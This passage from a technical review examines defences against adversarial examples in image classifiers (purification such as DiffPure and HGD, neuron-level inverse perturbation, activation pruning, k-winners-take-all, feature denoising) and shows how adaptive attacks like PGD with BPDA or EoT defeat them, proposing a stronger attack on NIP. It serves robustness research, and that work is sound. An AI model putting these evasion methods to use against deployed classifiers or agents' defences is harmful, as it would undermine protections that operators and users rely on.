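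Liao and colleagues called some of their tests white-box, but acknowledged in a footnote that these attacks were "oblivious", meaning unaware of the defence. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the denoiser and the classifier together. HGD is a differentiable network without randomness, so they could run ordinary PGD through the whole system. Accuracy at 4/255 fell to 0%, compared with about three quarters under defence-unaware attacks. Targeted attacks succeeded every time.

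HGD learned to restore the features of images with one kind of perturbation, computed against networks without a denoiser. Its loss did not limit the feature error for other perturbations of the same size, and PGD found some that the denoiser did not correct.

### What cleaning costs on unattacked images

An unattacked image contains no residue, so any loss of accuracy from cleaning it comes from the defence-induced shift alone. Chen and colleagues measured this loss when they compared NIP with older defences.

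| Cleaning method | VGG19 on CIFAR-10 | DenseNet on CIFAR-100 | LeNet-5 on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.04% | 74.61% | 98.26% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 90.95% | 74.61% | 97.47% |
| Sparse coding | 90.76% | 72.61% | 97.28% |
| Super-resolution | 76.84% | 66.49% | 97.38% |
| Spatial smoothing | 90.80% | 58.11% | 97.57% |
| JPEG compression | 89.04% | 45.65% | 97.47% |
| Total variance minimisation | 62.91% | 15.15% | 96.98% |

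These figures come from a paper proposing a competing method, so its researchers had little reason to tune the rival methods well. They used the best settings from the original papers, but settings chosen for large photographs may work poorly on 32 × 32 images. The differences between columns still make sense, because traffic signs have bold shapes that survive blurring, while telling apart 100 kinds of object in tiny photographs depends more on detail. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018), which also proposes a cleaning method, calls the loss of accuracy on clean images the biggest obstacle for most defences of this kind.

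Retraining the classifier on cleaned images can reduce the problem, since its features adapt to those images. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that total variance minimisation and quilting, which rebuilds an image from patches of clean ones, worked best with a classifier trained this way. But the defender then loses the main convenience of input cleaning, which is not having to change the classifier.

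Chen and colleagues also tested larger perturbations on CIFAR-10, using PGD examples for VGG19. At an ℓ2 size of 1.6, about three times the common budget, sparse coding and smoothing returned only around 30% of the examples to the correct class. They attribute this to a failure to restore the clean feature distribution. The result fits that explanation, but a larger perturbation would also leave more residue in the pixels, which could account for the result instead.

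### Diffusion purification, the strongest case

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which cleans an image in two stages. It first mixes the image with Gaussian noise:

x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise

The share a falls as the number of noise steps t rises. A diffusion model, trained to turn noise into natural images, then removes the noise over the same number of steps, usually 100 on CIFAR-10. At its noisiest, the image is about eight times as far from the clean image as the attacked image was, so the noise overwhelms the perturbation.

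The number of purification steps sets the balance between how much of the adversarial perturbation remains and how much shift the defence itself causes. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that short purification was easy to attack and that long purification lowered clean accuracy. According to *NADD* (2026), many methods preserve clean images by using little noise, but this leaves the methods weak against strong attacks. DiffPure's original paper also states that the method is too slow for real-time use and cannot handle colour corruptions.

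DiffPure does not return an attacked image to the clean one. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured an average ℓ2 distance from the clean image of 1.08 before purification and 3.64 after it. They explain the method's robustness by splitting the purified image in nearly the same way as the hidden-layer error above:

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + J_g(x) δ

DiffPure turns a clean image x into g(x), and the Jacobian J_g describes how strongly a perturbation of x moves the result away from g(x). Because g(x) lies some distance from x, accuracy on clean images falls from 94.8% to about 86%. But if the random draws stay fixed, purification shrinks a cloud of slightly perturbed copies from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. DiffPure therefore leaves only a small residue of the perturbation but changes the image a lot, while Liao and colleagues' pixel-trained U-Net made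 small changes and left a harmful residue.

The original paper reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned how well existing attacks test such defences, and later estimates are much lower. The tests below use different classifiers, image samples and definitions of a successful attack, so small differences between their results mean little.

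| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original paper, AutoAttack | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, PGD with EoT and full gradients | 46.84% |
| *ADBM*, full gradients with many EoT and attack steps | 45.83% |
| *A Stochastic Perspective*, attacker knows the random draws | 16.8% |
| Liu and Wei, attacker knows the random draws | 23.7% |
| Kassis and colleagues, one error in ten purifications counts | 17.19% |
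| Kassis and colleagues, majority vote over ten purifications | 39.45% |

Computing exact gradients through a hundred denoising steps takes a great deal of memory, so early tests relied on approximations. *ADBM* (2024) recomputed intermediate results to save memory and used more random samples. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in the gradient code of earlier work, including mismatched time steps. In their majority-vote test, 72.27% of images were still classified correctly under the BPDA approximation, against 39.45% with exact gradients. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), BPDA is weaker here because it ignores the cleaning step when it computes gradients. That works for JPEG and smoothing filters, which barely change a clean image, but diffusion changes the image substantially. This change made DiffPure look stronger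 in weak tests.

Randomness had a similar effect. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification: A Stochastic Perspective* (2024) gave the attacker the random draws that the defence would use, and concluded that purification mainly evades the attack instead of removing the perturbation. In Liu and Wei's tests, 71.9% of images were still classified correctly under PGD when the draws changed between attack and test, compared with 23.7% when they stayed the same. Averaging the attack over 15 draws with EoT lowered the first figure only to 59.3%. The averaged attack had a correlation of 0.17 with the best attack for the draws in the test.

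A real defender can keep the draws secret, so 23.7% does not predict accuracy against a single attempt. But Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiffHammer* that an attacker may be able to submit the same image repeatedly. When Kassis and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of ten purifications led to a wrong label, only 17.19% of images survived. With a majority vote, 39.45% survived, which is close to the 44.04% accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 2017 under AutoAttack. The vote is a real improvement on an undefended classifier, but it requires running the slow purification ten times for each image.

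### Attacks with no fine noise to remove

Cleaning methods rely on perturbations looking different from natural image content, which is not always the case. Liu and Wei's analysis shows that diffusion purification shrinks changes that lead away from natural images but largely preserves changes that lead from one natural-looking image towards another.

Kassis and colleagues built an attack from such changes. It applies smoothing filters whose weights vary from pixel to pixel, and optimises the weights until the purified image gets a wrong label. A learned measure of visual similarity keeps the result close to the original. Because neighbouring pixels change together, random noise does not hide the pattern. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept at most 3.13% of images correct even with a majority vote over 128 purifications, and on ImageNet it kept none. *TARO* (2026) repeated the attack on two standard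 diffusion purifiers and also measured 0.0%. TARO's own purifier, which optimises the image with the help of a diffusion model, was much more robust. These attacks have no ℓ∞ limit, so the results do not replace those at 8/255.

Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*, start from the hidden features. They pass the image through the first layers of VGG19 and treat the mean μ and spread σ of each channel as its style, and the pattern of high and low activations as its content. The attack rescales the style and keeps the pattern:

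new activation = s · (old activation − μ) + m · μ

In untargeted attacks, each channel's s and m can vary between 2/3 and 3/2. If a channel has the activations 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, then s = 3/2 and m = 2/3 change them to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. A decoder trained on pairs of images from the same class converts the altered activations back into a picture. The attacker adjusts s and m by gradient descent until the classifier mislabels the picture, while a second loss term keeps the picture faithful to the intended activations.

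The attacked images mostly differ from the originals in colour, lighting and texture. Viewers who had to pick the more realistic of two images chose the attacked one 41.9% of the time. The pixel changes were much larger than those from PGD, but the distances in feature space were similar. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 41.43% accuracy under PGD and 7.05% under the style attack. Passing images through the decoder without changing their style gave 77.35% accuracy, close to the network's clean accuracy of 77.84%, so the decoder did not cause the drop.

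Xu and colleagues tested detectors and hardened networks but not cleaning methods, and their attack changes pixels by far more than the hardened networks were trained to resist. Even so, JPEG compression or smoothing probably could not undo the attack, because these methods remove fine detail and a shift in colour or lighting contains little of it. A cleaner that corrected every unusual colour would also damage many ordinary photographs.

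### Shifted features or an adapting attacker?

Feature shift explains much of what goes wrong on a fixed set of attacked images. Liao and colleagues' U-Net failed when it learned from pixels but succeeded when it learned from hidden features. Feature shift also explains the accuracy losses on unattacked images, since no attacker is involved.

The same defence can do much worse when the attacker can compute perturbations through it. HGD's accuracy fell from about 75% to 0% at the same perturbation budget. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) ran a similar comparison on web-shop pages that an AI agent had to read. Against attackers who did not know the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added random noise. When the attacker could compute perturbations through the defence, accuracy fell to 8.3% and 12.1%. The test covered only 60 pages, and each page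 had to withstand the old perturbation as well as two new ones, but the drop is too large for that to explain much of it. The defence-induced shift cannot explain the drop either, because the cleaning step and the clean pages were the same in both tests.

Input cleaning seems to fail against informed attackers mainly because they can treat the cleaner and the classifier as one larger network and search for a perturbation that still fools the classifier after cleaning. Matching cleaned features more closely to clean ones on known attacks would not prevent this. These adaptive attacks still work through the hidden features, as any attack on an unchanged classifier must, so feature shift is present in every failure. But it does not explain why a defence that restores features on known attacks fails on new ones.

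Liu and Wei's measurements support this reading. They compared attacked and clean images in the feature space of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Ten steps of purification brought the attacked images closer to the clean ones, but robust accuracy with known random draws was only 0.1%. After 150 steps, the images were further from the clean ones than before purification, but robust accuracy was 35.3%. CLIP's features differ from those of the attacked classifier, so robustness could still be linked to the classifier's own activations. The degree to which purification shrank small changes to the input did predict robustness. Ten steps left 55% of their size, and 150 steps left 20%.

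## How strong is the evidence for neuron-level inverse perturbation?

Neuron-level inverse perturbation (NIP) uses an image's hidden activations to pick a stored perturbation, then adds it to the pixels. This is meant to strengthen "front" neurons, which have the most influence on the correct class, and weaken "tail" neurons, which have the least. A neuron's influence here is its activation multiplied by the rate at which the network's confidence in the predicted class rises with that activation. In most tests by Chen and colleagues, NIP returned more than 95% of successful adversarial examples to the correct class. But nearly all of these tests used attacks designed without knowledge of the defence, and the adaptive attacks that followed were weak.

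### The main results

Chen and colleagues ran 13 attacks on eight image classifiers, with two classifiers each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They compared NIP with ten other defences, mostly cleaning methods such as JPEG compression and smoothing.

They also built a version of NIP that adds its corrections to the activations of one hidden layer instead of to the pixels. The table gives the defence success rates of both versions for two of the networks, with 1,000 adversarial images per attack. DeepFool searches for a small change that moves an image across the nearest decision boundary. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools the network on many images. The uniform noise attack adds random noise until the label changes, and the pointwise attack is designed to change as few colour values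 as possible.

| Attack | VGG19 on CIFAR-10, pixels changed | VGG19, activations changed | LeNet-5 on GTSRB, pixels changed | LeNet-5, activations changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.10% | 94.80% | 95.20% | 91.20% |
| PGD | 99.30% | 96.10% | 99.60% | 91.70% |
| DeepFool | 94.90% | 54.90% | 77.50% | 51.80% |
| Universal perturbation | 98.00% | 75.00% | 51.70% | 32.10% |
| Uniform noise | 95.50% | 34.50% | 78.80% | 67.40% |
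| Pointwise | 99.30% | 99.50% | 98.90% | 93.80% |
| Boundary | 99.50% | 10.20% | 99.90% | 95.00% |

Changing the pixels worked better than changing the hidden activations in almost every case. Chen and colleagues suggest that activations differ more from attack to attack than pixel perturbations do, so a stored correction to the activations transfers less well between attacks. This can't be the whole explanation, because changing the activations restored only 10.20% of Boundary Attack images on VGG19 but at least 95% on the three other networks in the comparison.

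NIP did worst on traffic signs. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues blamed the size of the perturbations, which left some signs barely legible. That may be true of universal perturbations, but it doesn't fit the DeepFool results. On LeNet-5, the average ℓ2 size of the perturbations was 1.64 for DeepFool and 1.52 for PGD, yet NIP restored 77.50% of the DeepFool images and 99.60% of the PGD images.

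NIP did little harm to accuracy on unattacked images. Accuracy rose on five of the eight networks and fell on three, including LeNet-5, where it went from 98.26% to 95.51%. This compares well with the cleaning methods, some of which reduced accuracy far more.

The evidence that NIP repairs the hidden features is weaker. Chen and colleagues identified the five most influential neurons in a layer for clean images and for defended ones, then divided the number of neurons in both groups by the number in at least one. NIP scored higher on this measure than the other defences, and defences with higher scores tended to restore more labels. But NIP chooses its perturbations to strengthen this kind of neuron, so its high score partly results from its design. The measure also leaves out nearly all of the 512 neurons in the VGG19 layer they used. Adding the stored perturbations gave the activations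 a wider range than they had in the attacked images, which suggests that NIP causes a feature shift of its own.

The tests also covered two speaker-recognition networks and a service from the Chinese technology company Baidu, where success rates were 97.20% and 93.00%. Oddly, eight different attacks, including PGD and random noise, all fooled the undefended ResNet34 speaker-recognition network exactly 97.70% of the time and the other, DeepSpeaker, exactly 99.42% of the time. A ceiling, such as the network's clean accuracy, could produce identical figures, but the pointwise attack had a higher success rate on both networks.

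### NIP against other neuron-level defences

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues compared NIP with five defences that change activations or weights. Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) drops activations at random, and neuron selection (NS) tries to keep only the useful ones. Suri and Evans's method also works on individual neurons. Channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS) and sensitive neuron stabilising (SNS) retrain the network.

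| Defence | VGG19, FGSM | VGG19, PGD | VGG19, pointwise | SqueezeNet, PGD | ResNet20, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAP | 74.50% | 78.60% | 62.60% | 69.30% | 73.10% |
| NS | 30.30% | 35.20% | 23.10% | not tested | 32.40% |
| Suri and Evans | 67.30% | 68.10% | 55.20% | 62.00% | 69.00% |
| CAS | 89.90% | 96.20% | 95.70% | 73.40% | 94.20% |
| SNS | 80.20% | 90.10% | 80.10% | 86.70% | 90.70% |
| NIP | 96.10% | 99.30% | 99.30% | 100.00% | 99.50% |

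NIP came first in every test, but this ranking only covers attacked images of the kind used in the main tests and could be quite different against adaptive attacks. Chen and colleagues also reimplemented SNS themselves, so its results may not match those of the original.

SAP restored 78.60% of the PGD images on VGG19, even though it does not try to identify the attack or the correct class. Images that recover so easily were probably barely misclassified.

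NIP ran much faster than CAS, but the running times are hard to interpret. NIP took 39.50 seconds to process 1,000 attacked images with VGG19, and CAS took 1,005.61 seconds. A network that has already been retrained should classify images at about its normal speed, so the CAS figure probably includes the retraining, which is done only once. The earlier version of the paper reported that NIP took 2,259.55 seconds for 5,000 images on the same network, more than ten times as long per image. In that test, smoothing took about three seconds and sparse coding took more than seven hours.

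### How hard were the attacks?

Chen and colleagues list an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 for PGD, with 40 steps of 0.01. That budget is almost ten times the usual 8/255 and would let the attacker change each colour value by up to 76 levels out of 255. As listed, this is a very severe test.

The perturbations seem to have been tiny. One that used the whole budget on a CIFAR-10 image would have an ℓ2 size of about 16.6, but the earlier version of the paper gives an average of 0.28 for PGD on VGG19. That is equivalent to changing each colour value by about 1.3 levels, or about half of a single step of 0.01. The attack's success rates on all six networks that appear in both versions are the same to two decimal places, so the newer version does not seem to have used stronger PGD images.

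The attack software is a likely explanation. Chen and colleagues used Foolbox, a library of ready-made attacks, whose manual page *Gradient-based attacks* lists a budget of 0.3, a step size of 0.01 and 40 steps as the defaults for PGD. If the other defaults are left alone, Foolbox starts at 0.3 and adjusts the budget and step size together to search for a smaller perturbation that still works, stopping each run as soon as the label changes. Its version of FGSM similarly increases the change to every colour value until the network makes a mistake, rather than using a fixed amount. These settings suit measuring how small a perturbation can be, but they are a poor choice for testing a defence because they produce images just across the decision boundary, where many small disturbances could bring back the correct label.

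There is some reason to doubt the reported perturbation sizes. In the same table, uniform random noise with an ℓ2 size of 0.65 fooled VGG19 every time. That is about three levels out of 255 per colour value, and random noise at that level doesn't usually fool ordinary classifiers. Either the network was unusually fragile or some of the sizes are wrong. If the sizes are right, the main PGD test on CIFAR-10 was much weaker than the standard one, not ten times stronger.

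Chen and colleagues separately tested NIP against larger PGD perturbations. Its success rate dropped only slightly, up to an ℓ2 size of 1.6 on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on ImageNet images. This is better evidence than the main test because 1.6 is close to the size of a perturbation that uses the full 8/255 budget. The result makes it less likely that NIP works only on barely misclassified images, but the attacker still did not know about NIP.

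The entry called "AutoAttack" combines FGSM, PGD and a universal perturbation, and includes none of the four attacks in the standard suite of that name. It was weaker than PGD alone. Without a defence, AlexNet was fooled on 78.80% of images by the combination and 95.98% by PGD; for VGG19 on CIFAR-10, the figures were 84.50% and 99.92%. The PGD inside the combination had different settings, including a budget of 0.2 and large steps of 0.1, which may account for the gap. Even so, an attack with more than six times the usual budget should not fail on a fifth of the images when the network has no defence. NIP's results on this entry therefore can't be compared with robust accuracies under the standard AutoAttack.

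The source of the images in the ImageNet tests is also unclear. Chen and colleagues report 5,000 attacked images per attack, but the subset of ImageNet they used has only 1,300 test images. The rest must be repeats or come from elsewhere, perhaps from the training set. Networks are often more confident on images they were trained on, which could make the correct label easier to restore.

### One stored perturbation for every image

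By default, NIP stores as many perturbations as there are images to defend. It computes them in advance from clean images and picks one using a single number that measures how similar the incoming image's neurons are to a template. If the clean images included the originals of the attacked ones, the lookup could sometimes return a perturbation computed from the unattacked version of the same picture, which a real defender would never have.

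Chen and colleagues tested the defence with fewer stored perturbations. With 0.3 per image, the share of PGD images that NIP restored on VGG19 fell from 99.30% at the default to 90.70%, and the share restored by the version that changes activations fell from 96.10% to 72.80%. With only ten stored perturbations in total, NIP's success rate was still 82%. Ten perturbations can't include one made for each image, so a leak of this kind can't explain most of the result.

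The 82% figure also suggests that the perturbation doesn't have to fit the image very closely. A defender could then store ten patterns and skip most of the preparation, but an attacker would have only ten patterns to plan for. The result also raises the question of how much of the success depends on choosing the right neurons. A simple control would be to replace each stored perturbation with one of the same size computed from randomly chosen neurons. If this restored nearly as many labels, the influence ranking would matter little.

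NIP restored only about 50% of images from spatial attacks, which shift or rotate the picture instead of adding a pattern to it. Adding a stored pattern cannot turn a rotated picture back. NIP therefore does not defend against every kind of attack, even when the attacker does not adapt.

### The adaptive attacks

Chen and colleagues designed five adaptive attacks, and none succeeded on more than 31.10% of images. Their appendix gives details of four.

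The secondary adversarial attack starts from an image that NIP has already repaired and attacks it again with the original method. The adaptive loss attack (ALA) tries to do the reverse of NIP by changing the pixels to weaken front neurons and strengthen tail neurons. I-ALA repeats this for 20 steps. The table shows how often these attacks succeeded in tests of 1,000 images each.

| Attack | AlexNet on CIFAR-10 | ResNet20 on GTSRB | VGG19 on ImageNet images |
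|---|---|---|---|
| Second FGSM | 3.55% | 0.31% | 2.32% |
| Second PGD | 1.91% | 0.00% | 3.26% |
| Second pointwise attack | 4.58% | 0.76% | 1.22% |
| Second Boundary Attack | 0.28% | 0.60% | 0.91% |
| ALA, one step | 10.30% | 18.50% | 20.40% |
| I-ALA, 20 steps | 14.70% | 6.40% | 12.70% |

The fourth attack, S-ALA, is designed to change the label while keeping the neurons' influence close to its level for the clean image, so that NIP has less information to use. Its success rate rose as the number of steps increased from 10 to 30, then levelled off.

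The figures for the second attack are hard to believe as a measure of robustness. PGD fooled the undefended ResNet20 on 99.91% of images, but the second PGD attack, on repaired images, fooled it on none. Chen and colleagues explain that the inverse perturbation offsets the attack in advance. But if the attacked images went straight to the unchanged network, PGD should have fooled it again almost every time, because a repaired image is just another input. If NIP instead processed the images a second time, the attack was defence-unaware, because PGD computed its perturbation without accounting for that step. Either way, the result gives little information about an attacker who plans for NIP.

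ALA has a different problem because it does not optimise for a wrong label. It changes the outputs of a few neurons, three of each kind in these tests, and a network can still give the correct label when those outputs change. It also multiplies the raw gradient by 0.01, whereas FGSM uses only the gradient's signs, so the image may hardly change when the gradient is small. The success rates would be more informative alongside the rates for the same images without NIP. If ALA fooled the undefended network on only 20% of images, a rate of 20% with NIP would show no protection.

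For the adaptive attacks, Chen and colleagues also define defence success rate differently, as 100% minus the attack's success rate. This definition also counts images that the attack failed to flip, so the 89.70% they give for ALA on AlexNet is not comparable with the rates above 95% in the main tests.

I-ALA, the iterated version of ALA, did worse than ALA on two of the three networks, which is a recognised warning sign. The success rate fell from 18.50% with one step to 6.40% with 20 on ResNet20, and from 20.40% to 12.70% on VGG19. The first step of I-ALA is the same as ALA, so an attacker who checked the label after every step and kept the first image that worked could not do worse with more steps. Chen and colleagues interpret the small effect of extra steps as a sign that NIP is stable, and give AlexNet as their example, the only network where I-ALA did better. A simpler explanation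 is that the attack was optimising the wrong objective, and that later steps undid some of what the first had achieved by accident.

There may even be an error in the direction of the attack. As printed, the formula for ALA is:

x* = x + s · ∇ₓ (sum of front-neuron outputs − sum of tail-neuron outputs)

Following this gradient strengthens the front neurons and weakens the tail neurons, which is what NIP is supposed to do, so an attacker would need a minus sign in the formula. The missing sign could be a misprint that does not affect the code. If the code did follow the printed formula, ALA would mostly have helped the defence.

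S-ALA is the most relevant of the four attacks because it targets the information NIP uses. Chen and colleagues found that S-ALA did better when it put more weight on resembling a clean image and less on changing the label. They argue that the front and tail neurons NIP finds still separate correct from incorrect classifications, so the defence works even after the attacker has disguised their influence. They may be right, but S-ALA did not test this properly. Its objective combines influence and misclassification, but none of the four attacks computes the final classification loss through the lookup and the added perturbation, which is what an attacker who knows the defence would try first.

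### Publication and replication

Chen and colleagues posted the paper in 2021, withdrew it in 2022 because of problems in a figure, and reposted it in 2024 under a new title, with more attacks and datasets. They published it in 2025 in *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing*, a peer-reviewed journal. The withdrawal isn't strong evidence against the numerical results. Peer review is some evidence for them, though reviewers rarely rerun experiments. Other researchers don't seem to have published a replication of NIP or an attack on it. NIP was not among the nine test-time defences that Croce and colleagues attacked in 2022.

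The limitations Chen and colleagues acknowledged in the earlier version are the time NIP needs and its performance on larger perturbations. Their main reply to doubts about adaptive attackers is that their own five attacks had a low success rate, so the case for NIP's robustness depends heavily on how good those attacks were.

### An evaluation that would settle the matter

The missing attack is not difficult to build. Let r_k be the stored perturbation that NIP picks and scales for the current image. The defended classifier is then:

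F(x) = f(x + r_k)

A small change to x usually leaves the choice of k alone, so for that moment r_k is nearly a constant. (In the earlier version of NIP, its scale depends on the image's average brightness, which changes little and is easy to differentiate.) The gradient of the whole system is therefore close to the ordinary gradient of the network at the repaired image:

∇ₓ L(F(x), y) ≈ ∇L(f(·), y), evaluated at x + r_k

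The attacker would run NIP on the current image, compute this gradient, take a step within the budget, and repeat with a fresh lookup each time. This is an application of BPDA, and should be a good one, because adding a nearly constant pattern is almost the simplest thing a defence can do to an image. The remaining difficulty is that a step may cause the lookup to switch to another stored perturbation. The attacker can deal with that by averaging the loss over several of the most likely choices, or over all of them if there are only ten:

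maximise over permitted δ: (1/10) · [L(f(x + δ + r₁), y) + … + L(f(x + δ + r₁₀), y)]

This resembles EoT, except that the average is over stored perturbations instead of random draws.

NIP would probably do badly in this test when the base model is an ordinary network. For any one stored perturbation, the attacker faces the same vulnerable network at a slightly different image, and there is no obvious reason that image should be harder to attack. NIP could add robustness only if the attacker's changes kept altering which stored perturbation was looked up in ways that were hard to predict, or if the stored perturbations moved images far from the decision boundary. The second possibility is worth taking seriously, since NIP performed fairly well against larger fixed perturbations. If it is correct, an attacker would need a larger perturbation budget to fool the defended network than the undefended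 one.

A fair test would use the CIFAR-10 test set at the standard budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, and compute the stored perturbations from training images only. Croce and colleagues give the attacker the parameters of the classifier and any additional models, and in some cases the outside images a defence relies on. For NIP, the attacker should likewise have the template and all the stored perturbations. The attack should use a loss such as DLR, run for at least 100 steps from several starting points, and keep any image that fools the complete system. The testers should also run the Square Attack and a decision-based attack on the complete system, in case the lookup disrupts the gradients. They should also raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero.

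Tests of NIP against attackers who do not know about it should transfer perturbations that maximize the loss within the perturbation budget, as Croce and colleagues did, instead of stopping the attack at the first wrong label.

An evaluation should report robust accuracy with and without NIP, for both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network is needed because the ordinary one's accuracy may drop to almost zero either way, which would hide a small benefit. If NIP raised the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy by several percentage points under all of these attacks, the case for it would be much stronger than it is now. If it made no difference, NIP would not be a defence against attackers who know it is in use.

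## Does suppressing or reweighting vulnerable neurons make a network robust?

Suppressing or reweighting vulnerable neurons helps a little when the network also has adversarial training, but there is no good evidence that it works alone. The defences in this section change the hidden activations rather than the pixels. The apparent robustness of stochastic activation pruning and k-winners-take-all came from gradient masking. Feature denoising, channel reweighting and feature recalibration are used alongside adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, the better ones raise robust accuracy by two or three percentage points, and some others lower it.

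### Dropping activations at random

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) needs no retraining. It acts when an image arrives, and is more likely to drop small activations than large ones. In a layer with activations h_1 to h_n, each neuron gets a probability:

p_i = |h_i| / (|h_1| + … + |h_n|)

The defence makes r random draws with these probabilities, and may draw the same neuron more than once. It sets every neuron it never drew to zero and changes each of the others to:

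h_i / (1 − (1 − p_i)^r)

The denominator is the probability of drawing neuron i at least once. Dividing by it makes up for the runs in which the neuron is zero, so its average output over many runs is still h_i. With activations of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and two draws, the largest is kept 84% of the time and scaled up to 0.71, while the smallest is kept 19% of the time and scaled up to 0.53.

SAP is meant to stop the small shifts an attacker spreads over many neurons from adding up. But if a layer's average output stays the same, so does its average response to a perturbation. SAP does change the gradient. Each run computes it through a different set of surviving neurons, so a PGD step that suits one set may not suit the next. Athalye and colleagues traced SAP's apparent robustness to this randomness and broke the defence by averaging gradients over repeated runs, as in EoT, which led them to adversarial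 examples that SAP had not removed.

### Keeping only the largest activations

k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) replaces the ReLU. In each layer, it keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero:

output_i = h_i if h_i is among the k largest, otherwise 0

There is no randomness here, but the network has to learn with this rule in place, through either ordinary or adversarial training.

Suppose a layer keeps only the larger of two activations, 0.50 and 0.49, and sets the other to zero. The output is (0.50, 0). If an attacker lowers the first activation by 0.02, the output jumps to (0, 0.49). Just before the jump, the gradient with respect to the second neuron is zero, so backpropagation doesn't reveal that a tiny change would produce a very different output. A layer with thousands of neurons has many such jumps, which makes the gradient at one point a poor guide to the loss nearby.

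Tramèr and colleagues showed that k-WTA does not withstand an adaptive attack. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) attribute this failure to its top-k selection, which has no usable derivative. An attacker can instead estimate the slope by making many small random changes to the image and averaging their effects on the loss, which smooths out the jumps in the loss. As with SAP, the perturbations that fool the network still exist, but plain PGD has trouble finding them.

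### Noise with the shape of the feature shift

Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, also add randomness to the activations, but they fit it to the attack-induced feature shift. They attack the training images of an ordinary network and record the shift at one hidden layer. They then compute the covariance matrix C of these shifts, which records how much each neuron's shift varies and which neurons shift together. During both retraining and testing, they add Gaussian noise with covariance aC to the layer, where a sets the strength. They freeze the weights up to that layer and retrain the later layers on clean images for ten epochs. The later layers should learn to ignore the directions in which attacks usually move the activations.

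The main tests used a small convolutional network and Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale pictures of clothing. The table gives accuracies at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.16. The three noisy networks all have the same total noise.

| Attack | No noise | Equal noise in every neuron | Noise sized for each neuron | Full covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 0% | 4% | 8% | 33% |
| PGD | 0% | 9% | 13% | 35% |
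| FGSM | 16% | 35% | 39% | 50% |
| Square Attack | 6% | 59% | 71% | 75% |

In one place, Preble and colleagues give 55% for APGD at almost the same budget. They also give 55% at a budget of 0.10, which is probably the correct budget for that figure.

Adjusting the noise for each neuron separately added little against APGD and PGD, while including the correlations between neurons added a lot. This fits the earlier point that an attack moves activations along directions shared by many neurons, so a list of vulnerable neurons misses most of what matters. (When the noise was in the first layer, however, sizing it neuron by neuron worked better at all but the largest budget.)

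The noise can also be fitted to images that have not been attacked. When Preble and colleagues fitted it to images with ordinary Gaussian noise, accuracy under APGD was 69% at a budget of 0.04, compared with 72% for noise fitted to APGD images. At a budget of 0.18, it was 33%, compared with 25%. The covariance may therefore describe how the layer responds to small pixel changes in general.

These accuracies are probably too high. The defence is random, like SAP, and Preble and colleagues do not report averaging the attack's gradients over several draws of the noise. The noise would also weaken the Square Attack, which keeps a change only if the model's scores get worse, by making that comparison unreliable. Even under these attacks, adversarial training did better, with 74% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.1, compared with 57% for structured noise. Preble and colleagues present the method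 as a proof of concept. They also tried it on a vision transformer for CIFAR-10, where full covariance gave the best accuracy under PGD at 4/255 and 8/255 at the right noise strength, but more noise lowered accuracy on clean images.

### Penalising sensitive neurons

Training can also discourage neurons from shifting in the first place. Neuron-sensitivity training measures how far each neuron moves under attack:

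s_i = average over training images of |h_i(x + δ) − h_i(x)|

It then picks the neurons with the largest s_i and adds their shifts to the training loss:

loss = classification loss + λ · (sum of the shifts of the most sensitive neurons)

Sensitive neuron stabilising, which Chen and colleagues compared with NIP, is a method of this kind. It retrains the network, so perturbations computed against the original weights show only whether an attack transfers to the new ones.

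The penalty may do little for robustness by itself. Rescaling can satisfy it, as it can the training term of Mustafa and colleagues. Dividing a neuron's activation by ten and multiplying its outgoing weights by ten lowers s_i without changing any prediction. Penalising the few largest shifts would also barely affect an attack like the one in the two-layer example, which spread its effect over 100 neurons. The training requires attacked images, so when the penalty is combined with adversarial training, their effects are hard to separate.

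### Denoising feature maps

In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) compared the feature maps of clean and attacked photographs. Activations were mostly on the object in clean images but also appeared in unrelated parts of the picture in attacked ones. They treated these extra activations as noise and built a block that filters them out inside the network.

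Write u_i for the list of all channels' activations at position i of the feature map. The block first replaces it with a weighted average over every position j:

y_i = (w_i1 u_1 + … + w_iN u_N) / (w_i1 + … + w_iN)

w_ij = exp(θ(u_i) · φ(u_j) / √d)

Here N is the number of positions, d is the number of channels, and θ and φ are learned transformations. Positions with similar features get large weights, so the averaging tends to weaken isolated activations and preserves patterns that recur across the image. A further layer mixes the averaged channels, and the block adds the result to the original activations so the network can keep detail that the averaging would remove. Simpler filters, such as the mean or median of a small neighbourhood, also helped.

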